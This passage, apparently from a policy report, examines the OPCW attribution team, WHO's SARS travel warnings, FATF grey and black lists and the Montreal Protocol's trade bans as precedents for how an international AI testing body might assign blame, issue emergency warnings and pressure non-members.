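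Russia also objected that the vote created new obligations. The objection has some merit, because Article VII(7) requires each party to cooperate with the OPCW "in the exercise of all its functions", so every new function adds to the duties of all parties, including those that voted against it. The effect on Syria was small because Security Council Resolution 2118 of 2013 had already ordered it to give OPCW personnel immediate and unfettered access. The objection would be stronger from a country under no such order.

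On balance, the sponsors had the better reading of the Convention, provided the team made only findings of fact. Giving the Secretariat the power to rule that states had breached the Convention would have required amending it.

### Money, findings and a suspension

Opponents tried again to curb the new powers in November 2018, when the Conference met to approve the 2019 budget, but The Moscow Times reported that the Russian-backed attempt failed. The Conference approved a budget that included money for the team, and voluntary contributions were to provide about €1.3 million more. All members share the cost of the regular budget, and a member that falls two years behind on its payments loses its vote. Under *Certain Expenses*, acts that serve an organization's purposes are presumed valid, so states that opposed the team would probably still have to help pay for it.

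The dispute continued after the money was approved. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that a review conference later that month ended without an agreed final document because members disagreed over Syria and attribution.

The team began work in June 2019. Syria refused it entry, and it had no power to compel evidence, so it relied on witnesses, samples, weapon fragments, satellite images and information that governments chose to share. It blamed a party when it had "reasonable grounds" to believe that party was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. It has issued five reports.

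| Report | Attack | Party identified |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 2017: sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018: chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018: chlorine, 43 people killed | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015: sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016: chlorine, at least 35 people injured | Syrian air force |

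The fourth report is some evidence against the charge that the team existed only to accuse the Syrian government. But the Conference had still chosen to investigate one country, and the team could not answer that objection by working carefully.

The first report led to a penalty. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities connected with the Ltamenah attacks, disclose any other chemical weapons and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this. Article XII(2) allows the Conference to suspend a party's rights if it ignores such a request, and in April 2021 the Conference did so by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Syria could no longer vote or hold office in the Conference or the Council. The OPCW had never before punished a member in this way, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog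 reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

Syria remained a member and kept all its duties, including the duty to admit inspectors. The suspension had a firmer legal basis than the team, because the Convention expressly provides for suspension and governments imposed it. But those governments relied on the team's findings, so anyone who thought the team was unlawful could object to the suspension too.

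### Syria after Assad

President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany) reports that two months later the new authorities told the Director-General that they recognised all the OPCW's mandates, including the team's. The team then made its first investigative visit to Syria, and in its fifth report (OPCW, 2026) it thanked the government for "full and unfettered access".

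Under the 2021 decision, Syria would recover its rights only after completing every measure the Council had demanded. The Conference relaxed this condition in November 2025. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the Council restore the rights in view of any progress made, and stated that this set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, although Abdulghany notes that 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's declaration were still open.

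Syria's cooperation has produced much that seven years of pressure did not. Inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets in May 2026, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Syria's delegation told the Conference that the country had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents by November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). The work is far from complete, however, and the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* put the number of suspected sites at more than 100, beyond the 26 that Assad's government had declared.

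### What the majority settled

After the 2018 vote, the OPCW's Secretariat had to carry out the decision, the organization's budget paid for it, and the Council acted on the results. Opponents could not stop any of this from inside the organization.

The vote did not settle whether the decision was lawful because, as the International Court of Justice held in the WHO case, an organization cannot gain a power it lacks by following correct procedure. Article XIV of the Convention lets the Conference or the Council seek the Court's advice if the UN General Assembly agrees, but neither did so over the 2018 decision. Later practice does not prove that members now share the sponsors' reading of the Convention, because Russia, China and Iran were still voting in 2021 against measures that followed from the decision. Syria, the objector most directly affected, has since accepted the team, but its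 acceptance does not commit Russia to the sponsors' reading.

A majority vote could not make Syria admit the team either. The team worked from outside the country for more than five years and gained entry because the government changed.

### When a testing body declares a breach

An AI testing body would face a similar dispute if it began announcing that developers or states had broken the rules. Suppose a treaty requires each member to make its developers submit large models for testing before release, and requires an assembly of members to review compliance. If the body's staff discovered that a company had released a model without the required test, the OPCW's reasoning would allow them to report it, because the assembly cannot review compliance without the facts. The assembly would then decide whether the home state had broken the treaty, and that state's courts would decide whether the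 company had broken the law.

If the treaty only authorized the body to evaluate models and publish results, the body would have no power to review compliance that could imply a power to declare breaches. A two-thirds vote to start declaring them would then look more like the WHO's failed request for a court opinion on nuclear weapons.

The difference between where a weapon came from and who used it would matter even more for AI. If an AI agent attacked a hospital's computers, investigators might show that it ran on a particular open-weight model. That would identify the model's developer, but any of the thousands of people who could have downloaded the model might have launched the attack. Blaming the developer would require a separate finding that it had broken a duty of its own, such as testing the model before publishing it.

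Investigators would also need records from the company that ran the agent or rented out the servers, and the company's home state could withhold them, as Syria withheld access. A state that had voted against the investigation would have an excuse to do so. Founders who want a testing body to assign blame should therefore write that power into the treaty, along with the standard of proof, the accused party's right to reply, and a duty on members to preserve and hand over the records.

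## The World Health Organization's travel warnings during SARS

In 2003 the staff of the World Health Organization (WHO) used a new power before the organization's members had voted on it, unlike the OPCW's staff, whose members voted first. During the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new pneumonia that killed about one in ten of the people it infected, WHO staff advised travellers to avoid Toronto, Hong Kong and several other places, although no rule mentioned such advice. WHO's members endorsed its global alerts in May 2003 and wrote the practice into binding regulations two years later.

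### Rules for three diseases

The International Health Regulations date from 1969. They initially covered six diseases, but by 1981 they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. They did not require governments to report an unknown pneumonia.

WHO could issue recommendations under the International Health Regulations only after a government had reported an outbreak. *WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) describes this requirement as a national veto in practice, because many governments did not report outbreaks. The WHO secretariat's report to members, *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), attributed their silence to fear of losing trade and tourism.

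The secretariat had already found a partial way around the veto. From 1998 it also collected reports from doctors, laboratories and online networks, a practice the World Health Assembly approved in 2001. China's government at first denied the SARS outbreak, but WHO learned of it from such sources.

### From an alert to advice against travel

WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003 and a second three days later, when Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland called SARS a worldwide health threat. David Heymann, who ran WHO's work on communicable diseases, later said his staff had issued the second alert on a Saturday, before they could speak to all governments or WHO's advisory bodies. The SARS Commission's *WHO Travel Advisory*, part of an Ontario public inquiry's report, quotes his account.

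On 27 March WHO recommended screening air passengers leaving affected areas. On 2 April it advised people to postpone all but essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong, the Chinese province where the outbreak began. PBS (2003) reported that WHO had never before issued such advice because of a disease. The same day, China reported 361 new cases in Guangdong for March, according to UN News (2003). WHO also publicly criticised China for withholding information, although it did not normally criticise members in public.

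WHO extended the advice to Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto on 23 April. It later added other places, including Inner Mongolia, Tianjin and Taipei (UN News, *WHO extends SARS-related travel advice to Hebei province in China*).

### Canada's protest

WHO considered the size of an outbreak, its spread in the community and whether travellers had carried the disease abroad when deciding whether to advise against travel. *Why was Toronto included in the World Health Organization's SARS-related travel advisory?*, by WHO official Rodier (2003), gives the thresholds as 60 current cases and five new cases a day.

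The advice surprised Canadian officials. A WHO official told the Ontario inquiry that the organization had sent an email in advance, but the inquiry could not confirm this. On 24 April, the federal health department formally challenged the advice in a letter (Health Canada, 2003).

Canada had good arguments against the warning about Toronto. A federal review, which the SARS Commission quotes, found that nobody had validated WHO's criteria as grounds for a travel warning. On 23 April, Singapore had 189 probable cases and Toronto had 140, yet WHO did not warn people against visiting Singapore. Only one of the six people thought to have carried SARS out of Canada was a visitor returning home, so keeping visitors away would not have stopped the other five. WHO's reasons also changed. Its notice of 23 April acknowledged that every reported case in Toronto had a known link to an earlier one, but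 an official later told the inquiry that untraced cases had been one of the grounds for the warning.

Ontario's health minister flew to Geneva with experts, and on 29 April Brundtland announced that the advice would end the next day. According to WHO's *Travel advice for Toronto, situation in China* (2003), there were fewer cases, no new confirmed exports and no community transmission in the previous 20 days. Canada had also promised to screen passengers at airports. By this count, community transmission had stopped about two weeks before WHO issued the advice. WHO may not have known that, because Ontario and the federal government were slow to share data. The Canadians were also too confident, because the virus was still spreading in a Toronto hospital, and a second outbreak followed in May.

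Nobody has produced a sound estimate of what the advice itself cost. The Ontario inquiry's figure of C$950 million in losses to Toronto, including C$570 million in travel and tourism, comes from a study of SARS as a whole. Paquin, in *Was WHO SARS-related Travel Advisory for Toronto Ethical?*, attributes a loss of over $1.1 billion to the advice, but many visitors would have avoided a city with a deadly new disease anyway, and the advice was in force for only a week.

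### Why governments followed advice that bound nobody

Other governments adopted WHO's advice. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Updated Travel Advice regarding SARS* explains that the ministry changed its advice on Toronto "to keep in line with" WHO's. Even the Canadian province of Nova Scotia advised its residents to postpone non-essential trips to the city, though the advice stood for only a few hours. A health minister who ignored WHO's warning would have had to answer for any traveller who brought SARS home. Following it did the minister little harm because Toronto bore most of the loss.

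Taiwan had even less say, because it has no seat in WHO. WHO twice refused to remove Taiwan from its travel warning list before doing so in June. According to PBS, Taiwan's director of disease control told Reuters that the economy could not have withstood the warning much longer. The third-state rule did not protect Taiwan, because WHO had imposed no duty on it.

WHO has had much less success advising governments to keep their borders open. At least 58 countries, including Canada, went beyond its recommendations on travel and trade during the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016. During the COVID-19 pandemic, almost every country restricted travel against WHO's advice, according to Dias Simões (2022). An international body's advice seems to influence governments most when it gives them a reason to do what they already find politically safe.

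### Whether the secretariat had the authority

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen argue that WHO broke with its mandate and established practice by publicly shaming governments and issuing travel warnings. They compare this to a national state of emergency, in which the executive decides whether an emergency exists and how to respond. WHO has no police, but they argue that its decisions still set the agenda for governments in a crisis.

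WHO officials told the Ontario inquiry that they had relied on the International Health Regulations. This argument is weak because SARS was not one of the three diseases the regulations covered. Heymann described the response as a "rollout" of how WHO hoped the regulations would work in future, which suggests that he was applying rules WHO's members had not yet adopted. The World Health Assembly's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003) refers to a need for urgent action "not addressed by the Regulations".

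WHO's constitution is a better basis for the travel warnings, because WHO's functions include providing information and counsel on health and advancing work against epidemics. A warning about a contagious disease fits these functions far better than the question of whether nuclear weapons are legal, which the International Court of Justice declined to answer in 1996.

The American lawyer David Fidler is more cautious about the text. In *Developments involving SARS, International Law, and Infectious Disease Control* (2003), he finds no express power to issue global alerts in either the constitution or the regulations, and calls WHO's authority "unclear". But he notes that members accepted the alerts. Only Canada protested, and it challenged the advice on Toronto without disputing WHO's right to give such advice.

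A few weeks of silence during an epidemic is weak evidence of agreement, especially from governments that wanted WHO to lift a warning. The constitution's wording supports the secretariat more strongly. WHO probably had the power to give this advice, but members had not agreed on a procedure or criteria for using it, and WHO did not have to hear Canada first. The constitution also allows WHO's Executive Board to authorise the Director-General to take emergency steps against epidemics, so the founders seem to have expected governments to have some part in such decisions.

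### What members approved, and what they refused

On 28 May 2003 the World Health Assembly asked the Director-General to take account of unofficial reports and to alert the world to serious threats. WHO could issue an alert only after informing the government concerned, and only under criteria and procedures developed jointly with its members.

The secretariat had also proposed that its teams could investigate outbreaks on site after only informing the government. The Assembly dropped that wording and provided for studies in collaboration with national authorities. As Fidler explains, newspapers were therefore wrong to report that WHO could now inspect without an invitation. Members had accepted that WHO could issue warnings without a state's consent, but they still required consent before its teams could enter.

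WHO's *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003) presented the resolution as confirming authority the organization already had. Because the resolution was not binding, it could not create new legal powers, but it is good evidence of how members understood the existing ones. According to a Washington Post report that Fidler cites, WHO had first wanted to put the powers in the regulations immediately, but feared that members might refuse.

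Members had reason to be pleased with the alerts. Rodier wrote that the worst outbreaks had all begun before 12 March, and that 21 of the 22 other countries that had found cases since then had seen very little or no onward spread. But those countries may also have received fewer infected travellers, and the comparison doesn't show that the advice against travel helped.

### The 2005 regulations

WHO's members unanimously adopted new regulations in 2005, and these took effect in 2007. Under WHO's constitution, which governments accept when they join, regulations bind every member that does not reject them within a set period.

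WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* replaced the list of three diseases with a general category, the public health emergency of international concern. Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. WHO may use unofficial reports, but before acting on them it must consult the government of the country concerned and try to verify them. That government has 24 hours to give an initial reply.

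The Director-General decides whether an emergency exists after consulting an expert committee. Recommendations are expressly non-binding. They expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, and they should restrict travel and trade no more than reasonable alternatives would. A country that goes further than the recommendations and significantly interferes with international traffic must give WHO its reasons.

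If these rules had applied to Toronto, Canada could have presented its data to the committee before WHO issued the advice. At least one committee member should have been an expert nominated by Canada. But Brundtland could still have overruled both Canada and the committee. For this reason, Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen consider the duty to consult a very weak check, although Adam Kamradt-Scott, whom they cite, thinks it significant.

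### Swine flu tests the safeguards

In April 2009 Director-General Margaret Chan declared the first emergency under the new regulations, over H1N1 influenza, or swine flu. WHO disclosed only the name of the expert committee's chair, to protect members from outside pressure. In early May it removed severity from its website's definition of a pandemic without public discussion, and in June it declared H1N1 a pandemic.

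That declaration had legal effects through contracts WHO had not signed. According to a study that Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen cite, 22 European governments had agreed to buy vaccines if a pandemic occurred, and the declaration directly triggered 11 of these agreements. The outbreak was fairly mild, and governments never used many of the doses. When WHO published the names of the committee's members in 2010, several turned out to have close ties to companies that had profited.

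An official review found no direct evidence that industry had influenced WHO. The review criticised the secrecy and the handling of conflicts of interest, but considered the new definition consistent with WHO's original intent. The 2005 safeguards could not have prevented the change of definition, because the pandemic alert system came from WHO's influenza guidance, not the regulations. An organization can therefore avoid the limits on one power by using another with similar effects.

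### The 2024 amendments and the American withdrawal

In June 2024 the Assembly amended the regulations by consensus, with COVID-19 in mind. It added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely or is likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems, and disrupts economies and societies. The amendments also created a committee of states to help implement the regulations and added commitments on access to medical products and on finance. They took effect for most countries in September 2025.

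The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, shortly before the deadline. Its health department wrongly claimed that they would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions, when WHO's recommendations remained non-binding. American officials could have made a better argument by citing the Toronto case, where WHO's non-binding advice had much the same effect as a restriction.

In January 2025, President Trump had ordered the United States to leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO can still warn travellers about an American city, as it did about Taipei, but American officials no longer vote on the rules for such warnings. It is less clear whether the older version of the regulations still binds the United States, because it has no provision for a party that leaves the organization.

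### Emergency warnings about AI

An AI body with a fixed list of covered systems could face the same problem as WHO, whose regulations covered only three diseases when SARS appeared. A general definition of an emergency would cover new kinds of systems without an amendment. The definition should describe the danger, such as an AI agent spreading across hospital networks in several countries, rather than the type of model.

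Suppose security researchers report such an agent and the developer's home state says nothing. The AI body could give the state and the developer 24 hours to respond, consult experts and then advise hospitals to disconnect the affected software. Hospital managers would probably comply for the same reason health ministers did in 2003. If laws or insurance contracts required customers to stop using a model whenever the body declared an emergency, its advice would become a restriction, much as the pandemic declaration triggered an obligation to buy vaccines.

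Honest reporting needs protection too. Rodier acknowledged that countries might look at Toronto and become less open about future outbreaks. If a developer reports a dangerous incident and then loses its customers, other developers learn to keep quiet. The AI body could publish the practical warning at once and withhold the developer's name where users do not need it to protect themselves.

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggest that one body should declare an emergency and another should choose the measures. But if member governments had to make the declaration, they might delay it, and a powerful home state might block it. A compromise would let the head of an AI body issue a warning that expires after 14 days unless a committee of members confirms it. No single state should be able to veto the confirmation. The body should also publish its experts' names and financial interests from the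 start, since many people who understand advanced AI are employees or shareholders of the companies that build it.

International organizations can keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. In *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, published by E-International Relations, Kreuder-Sonnen calls this a ratchet and contrasts it with the rollback after swine flu, when the backlash led to several limits on WHO's authority. He argues that a power tends to survive if people believe it was necessary and effective, and to shrink if its drawbacks look excessive. The organization therefore has an incentive to promote its own account of the crisis. WHO's secretariat did so in 2003 and 2004, with a series of publications arguing that SARS had justified its wider role.

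WHO's permanent rules were better than its improvised practice because members added conditions. The founders of an AI body could make a similar improvement more likely by requiring any emergency practice outside its mandate to lapse after six months unless members approve it. Before that vote, reviewers whom the body's head did not appoint should report on whether the measures worked and what they cost. After swine flu, by contrast, WHO's Director-General appointed the members of its review committee.

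## Financial blacklists and trade bans against non-members

WHO's travel warning put pressure on Taiwan, a non-member, only as a side effect of protecting travellers. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, has deliberately put pressure on non-members since 2000. It lists countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks warier of customers in those countries. The members of the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, agreed to ban trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. An AI testing body with few members might try either a blacklist or a trade ban.

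### How a small group came to judge nearly everyone

Ministers set up FATF in 1989, according to Asianet Newsable's *FATF removes Algeria, Namibia; adds Bosnia, Iraq to monitoring list* (2026). They signed no treaty, and FATF's mandate expressly creates no legal rights or obligations. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper by Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), lists the founders as the G7 countries, the European Commission, Australia and seven smaller European states.

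In 1990 the members agreed on forty recommendations for their own laws, such as making banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Criminals could avoid these rules by moving money through a country that had none, so the members soon took an interest in the laws of non-members. They encouraged regional bodies to adopt the same standards, beginning in the Caribbean in 1992. In 2005 the UN Security Council strongly urged all states to follow the recommendations but did not require them to.

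FATF still has only about forty members. But its network, including nine regional bodies, now covers more than 200 jurisdictions and observers, according to Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026).

### The blacklist of 2000 to 2006

In February 2000 FATF published 25 criteria for identifying "non-cooperative countries and territories". They covered gaps in financial regulation, company laws that let owners hide their identity, refusal to help foreign investigators, and a lack of staff or money for enforcement. A country that allowed anonymous bank accounts, for example, met one of the criteria even if it had never promised FATF to forbid them.

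FATF examined 47 countries or territories in two rounds and listed 23 of them as non-cooperative, 15 in 2000 and eight in 2001, according to its *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*. The first list included Russia, Israel, the Philippines, the Bahamas, Liechtenstein and Nauru. Each government could comment on a draft report and discuss it with FATF face to face, but FATF's members made the final decision.

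To get off the list, a government had to pass laws that fixed the main faults and then show that it was applying them. The Bahamas and Liechtenstein did this within a year. Russia left the list in 2002 and joined FATF the following year. Nauru, which had licensed hundreds of banks with no real offices, took until 2005, and FATF asked its members to apply countermeasures in the meantime. Myanmar was the last to leave, in October 2006.

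### Today's lists

FATF now keeps two lists, which it updates three times a year. The blacklist, for the most serious cases, consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Countries on the grey list have promised to fix serious weaknesses by agreed dates (FATF, *grey list*, 2026). In June, FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries and territories, including Kenya, Kuwait, Vietnam and Monaco. On 30 October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). That left 18 countries and territories on the grey list.

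Most listings begin with a peer review. In the procedure Lagarda and Verastegui describe, about five experts from other countries study a country's laws and visit for about ten working days. They then have at least 27 weeks to finish their report with the country's comments, and FATF's plenary meeting settles the final wording. The latest round of reviews, which began in late 2025, gives more weight to whether the rules work in practice.

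A country with poor results gets time to improve before FATF decides whether to list it. Côte d'Ivoire went on the grey list in October 2024 with a plan to improve bank supervision and access to information about company owners. In June 2026 FATF found the plan substantially complete and sent a team to check, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Côte d'Ivoire left the list four months later. Sovereign Group's *The FATF and EU black and grey lists* (2023) counted 98 countries that FATF had listed since 2007, of which 72 had made the necessary reforms and left.

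### From a finding to a closed account

FATF publishes its findings and asks governments to act, but it has no power to block payments itself. It calls for stricter checks on customers and transactions involving blacklisted countries. For Iran and North Korea, it also calls for countermeasures, such as banning banks from opening branches there.

Governments then decide what their own banks must do. According to the National Law Review, an American bank's duties come from American law, not from a FATF listing. In 2016, for example, the US Treasury barred American banks from holding correspondent accounts for North Korean banks. A foreign bank uses such an account to make payments in another currency, and without access to one in dollars, it has great difficulty taking part in world trade.

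The grey list has an effect because banks choose to act on it. FATF does not ask for automatic extra checks on grey-listed countries. But many banks build country risk ratings into their compliance software and update them when FATF publishes its list, according to Lagarda and Verastegui. A higher rating can lead to more questions, slower payments or the closure of a correspondent account, which bankers call de-risking.

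Banks close the accounts of small foreign banks because governments can impose heavy fines for weak anti-money-laundering controls. TD Bank, a Canadian bank, agreed in 2024 to pay about $3 billion over failures in these controls at its American operations. A small foreign bank may bring in a few thousand dollars in fees, which is too little to justify the risk of a fine.

Regulators in non-member countries also pass on FATF's lists. The Bahamas is not a member and was on the first blacklist, but its securities regulator encourages firms to consider the grey list in their risk assessments (Securities Commission of The Bahamas, *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions under Increased*, 2026).

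### What a grey-listing costs

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, contains the best-known estimate of how much less foreign money enters a country around the time FATF lists it. Comparing listed and unlisted countries would not isolate the effect of listing, because listed countries are often poorer or less stable, and investors might avoid them anyway.

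Kida and Paetzold therefore had to control for other influences on investment, such as interest rates, exchange rates and credit ratings. With variations and combinations they had 2,842 candidate variables, far too many for an ordinary regression. They used a technique called lasso, which chooses the weights β that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-x_i'\beta)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j|$$

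Here $y_i$ is the capital inflow in one observation and $x_i$ contains the candidate variables. The first term measures how badly the model fits the data. The second penalizes every nonzero weight, so variables that add little to the fit drop out. A larger λ removes more of them.

The study selected variables twice, first for predicting capital inflows and then for predicting grey-listing. It then put both sets into an ordinary regression with a marker for grey-listing. Without the second selection, a variable that strongly predicts listing but only weakly predicts inflows might be left out, which could bias the result.

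The final sample covered 81 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, including 28 that FATF had listed. Capital inflows to listed countries fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 3.6 per cent.

These percentages are shares of quarterly GDP, so for a country that produces $40 billion a year, a fall of 7.6 per cent means about $760 million less foreign money per quarter. The loss probably shrinks over time, because Kida and Paetzold's separate analysis of the quarters around a listing shows inflows dropping sharply and then recovering.

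The estimate depends on choices in the analysis. The main result averages over the period from three quarters before the listing to three quarters after it. With one quarter on each side, the fall is 4.8 per cent. Grey-listing observations make up only about 0.7 per cent of the data, and adding artificial observations similar to the real ones reduced the estimate to 6.3 per cent. The method also cannot control for unmeasured factors. If a bank scandal both frightened investors and led FATF to list the country, the estimate would attribute some of the scandal's effect to the listing.

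Lagarda and Verastegui found a much smaller effect with newer data on 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had listed. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million for the same imaginary country. They also tested for a sudden change at publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the listing itself matters, because a country's underlying problems rarely change on the day FATF publishes. After a country left the list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the effect reversed.

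The smaller figures are more believable because they come from more listed countries and two different methods gave roughly the same results. Most earlier studies also found small effects or none. One study of payment messages, which Kida and Paetzold summarise, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments but did not consistently send fewer. All these figures describe money that passes through banks, so they miss any that moved to informal channels or cryptocurrency. They also do not show whether listed countries had less money laundering afterwards.

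### Judged by other countries' rules

None of the 23 countries and territories on FATF's first blacklist was a member at the time, so they had no vote on the forty recommendations, the 25 criteria or the decision to list them. Many were small islands whose economies depended on offshore banking, and the countries judging them had large financial centres that competed for the same money.

FATF also put pressure on its own members. In 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria over anonymous savings accounts, and Austria abolished the accounts. Unlike non-members, however, Austria had helped write the rules. The United States received the lowest possible rating in 2016 for its rules on identifying company owners, but FATF has never listed it. A new review of the United States is due for publication in December 2026, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco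 from Grey List*.

FATF answered some of this criticism. It stopped adding countries to the old blacklist after 2001. The IMF and the World Bank agreed to help with assessments on the understanding that FATF would not start another round of blacklisting. Members and non-members now go through reviews by the same method, and FATF has grey-listed members too, including Iceland in 2019, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. Countries outside FATF can take part through their regional bodies. Since 2024, a few have also attended its meetings as guests, beginning with the Cayman Islands and Senegal.

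These reforms make it harder to argue that FATF holds outsiders to different rules than its own members. But members still control the standards and the lists, so outsiders don't have an equal share in making the rules. By Buchanan and Keohane's test, FATF does fairly well on openness, since it publishes its method and most of its findings. Its claim to bring benefits is weaker as long as nobody can show how much crime the lists prevent.

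Lagarda and Verastegui found that emerging and developing economies bore most of the fall in inflows. They cite studies that link grey-listing to less development aid and lending from international institutions, and other researchers who argue that it traps poor countries in superficial compliance. A country may pass the laws FATF wants but lack the trained investigators to apply them. FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the results assessed in the least developed countries were rated as having low effectiveness. FATF agreed the same week to introduce assessments suited to low-capacity countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). It had already decided in 2024 to stop prioritising these countries for listing unless they posed a significant risk.

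Charities have trouble for much the same reason as small banks. A charity that sends $50,000 to a clinic in Yemen earns its bank very little, and the bank could face a large penalty if the money reached an armed group. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an American coalition, about two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported problems with banks. The survey measured the effect of financial crime rules in general, not of FATF's lists. Governments can also use FATF's standards as an excuse. Turkey cited them in 2020 to justify a law that let its interior minister suspend charity staff facing terrorism charges.

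FATF now tells governments that stricter checks on Myanmar should not disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or money that migrants send home. In June 2026 it also changed its standards on humanitarian exemptions. These instructions are sensible, but FATF cannot penalise a bank that refuses a charity's payment.

### When pressure on outsiders is lawful

The third-state rule does not protect a listed country, just as it did not protect Taiwan, and international law leaves governments fairly free to stop trading with each other. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that American economic measures, including a trade embargo and a 90 per cent cut in the quota for Nicaraguan sugar, did not breach the customary rule against intervention in another state's affairs. The embargo did, however, violate a treaty between the two countries.

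Trade agreements set tighter limits. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles in essentially the same way it did. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against the ban in 1998, partly because American officials had not considered whether different methods might work as well elsewhere. The United States then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised policy in 2001. A group of states that restricts imports for safety reasons therefore has a stronger legal case if outsiders can qualify by achieving the same result.

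### The Montreal Protocol's exemption for outsiders

The Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. If only some countries had cut production, factories could have moved to the others and kept selling to everyone. *Article 4* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat) closed off most of that trade. It required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Later bans covered exports to non-parties and imports of products containing the chemicals.

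A country could avoid the import bans without joining. Paragraph 8, as printed in the East German official gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989)), allowed imports from a non-party if a meeting of the parties determined that it fully complied with the control measures and trade rules and had submitted its data. The parties made such a decision on Colombia in 1992. According to an archived message from the Global Atmosphere Division, non-parties had to give notice that they complied and supply figures by 31 March 1993, and a small committee of parties helped check the data.

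The exemption weakens the objection that members are punishing a country for refusing to sign, because a non-party could keep trading if it cut its production. Non-parties that did not cut production were causing the harm the treaty was meant to prevent. But the parties still wrote the standard and judged compliance, so an outsider depended on decisions in which it had no vote.

The parties later used amendments to add some substances that the original treaty did not cover, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Paragraph 9 of the current article, on the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's site, therefore defines a non-party separately for each substance. A state that accepted the controls on CFCs but not those on a chemical added later counts as a party for the first and a non-party for the second. It keeps its right to refuse the new controls, but it can lose trade in that chemical.

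South Korea, which exported cars and electronics that could contain CFCs, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified it. Fear of trade bans was only part of the reason, since rich countries also paid poorer ones to replace the chemicals and manufacturers had found substitutes. Because almost every country joined, the parties seldom had to use the bans.

### Who would play the banks' part for AI

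Suppose an AI testing body set up by a group of states reports that a non-member lets its developers release untested models that can attack power grids. The body cannot inspect those developers, but it could ask its members to put pressure on them through the companies that supply their computing power or through public buyers of AI.

Cloud providers are the closest equivalent to banks because they rent computers to developers, have customer records and can cut off service. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some who trained large models. Members of a testing body could pass similar laws and require extra checks on developers from listed countries.

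Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. When one of these cloud providers refuses to host a foreign model, it may be hurting a competitor of a company it partly owns. That gives it a commercial reason to obey the blacklist, so others have reason to doubt its motives when it goes further than the blacklist requires.

Chip sellers would be less willing than banks to cut off a developer. A bank gives up little income when it closes a small account, whereas a chip company might lose an order worth billions. It would probably refuse the sale only if its government's export controls required it to. The effect would also be slow, because the developer could keep using the chips it already had.

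Restricting public procurement requires the least new law. A government can decline to buy an untested model for its hospitals, much as Australia barred DeepSeek from government systems, although procurement agreements may limit how far it can discriminate between suppliers. Officials who follow the testing body's list can also cite it to defend their decisions if something goes wrong. But these restrictions would not hurt a developer that doesn't sell to governments.

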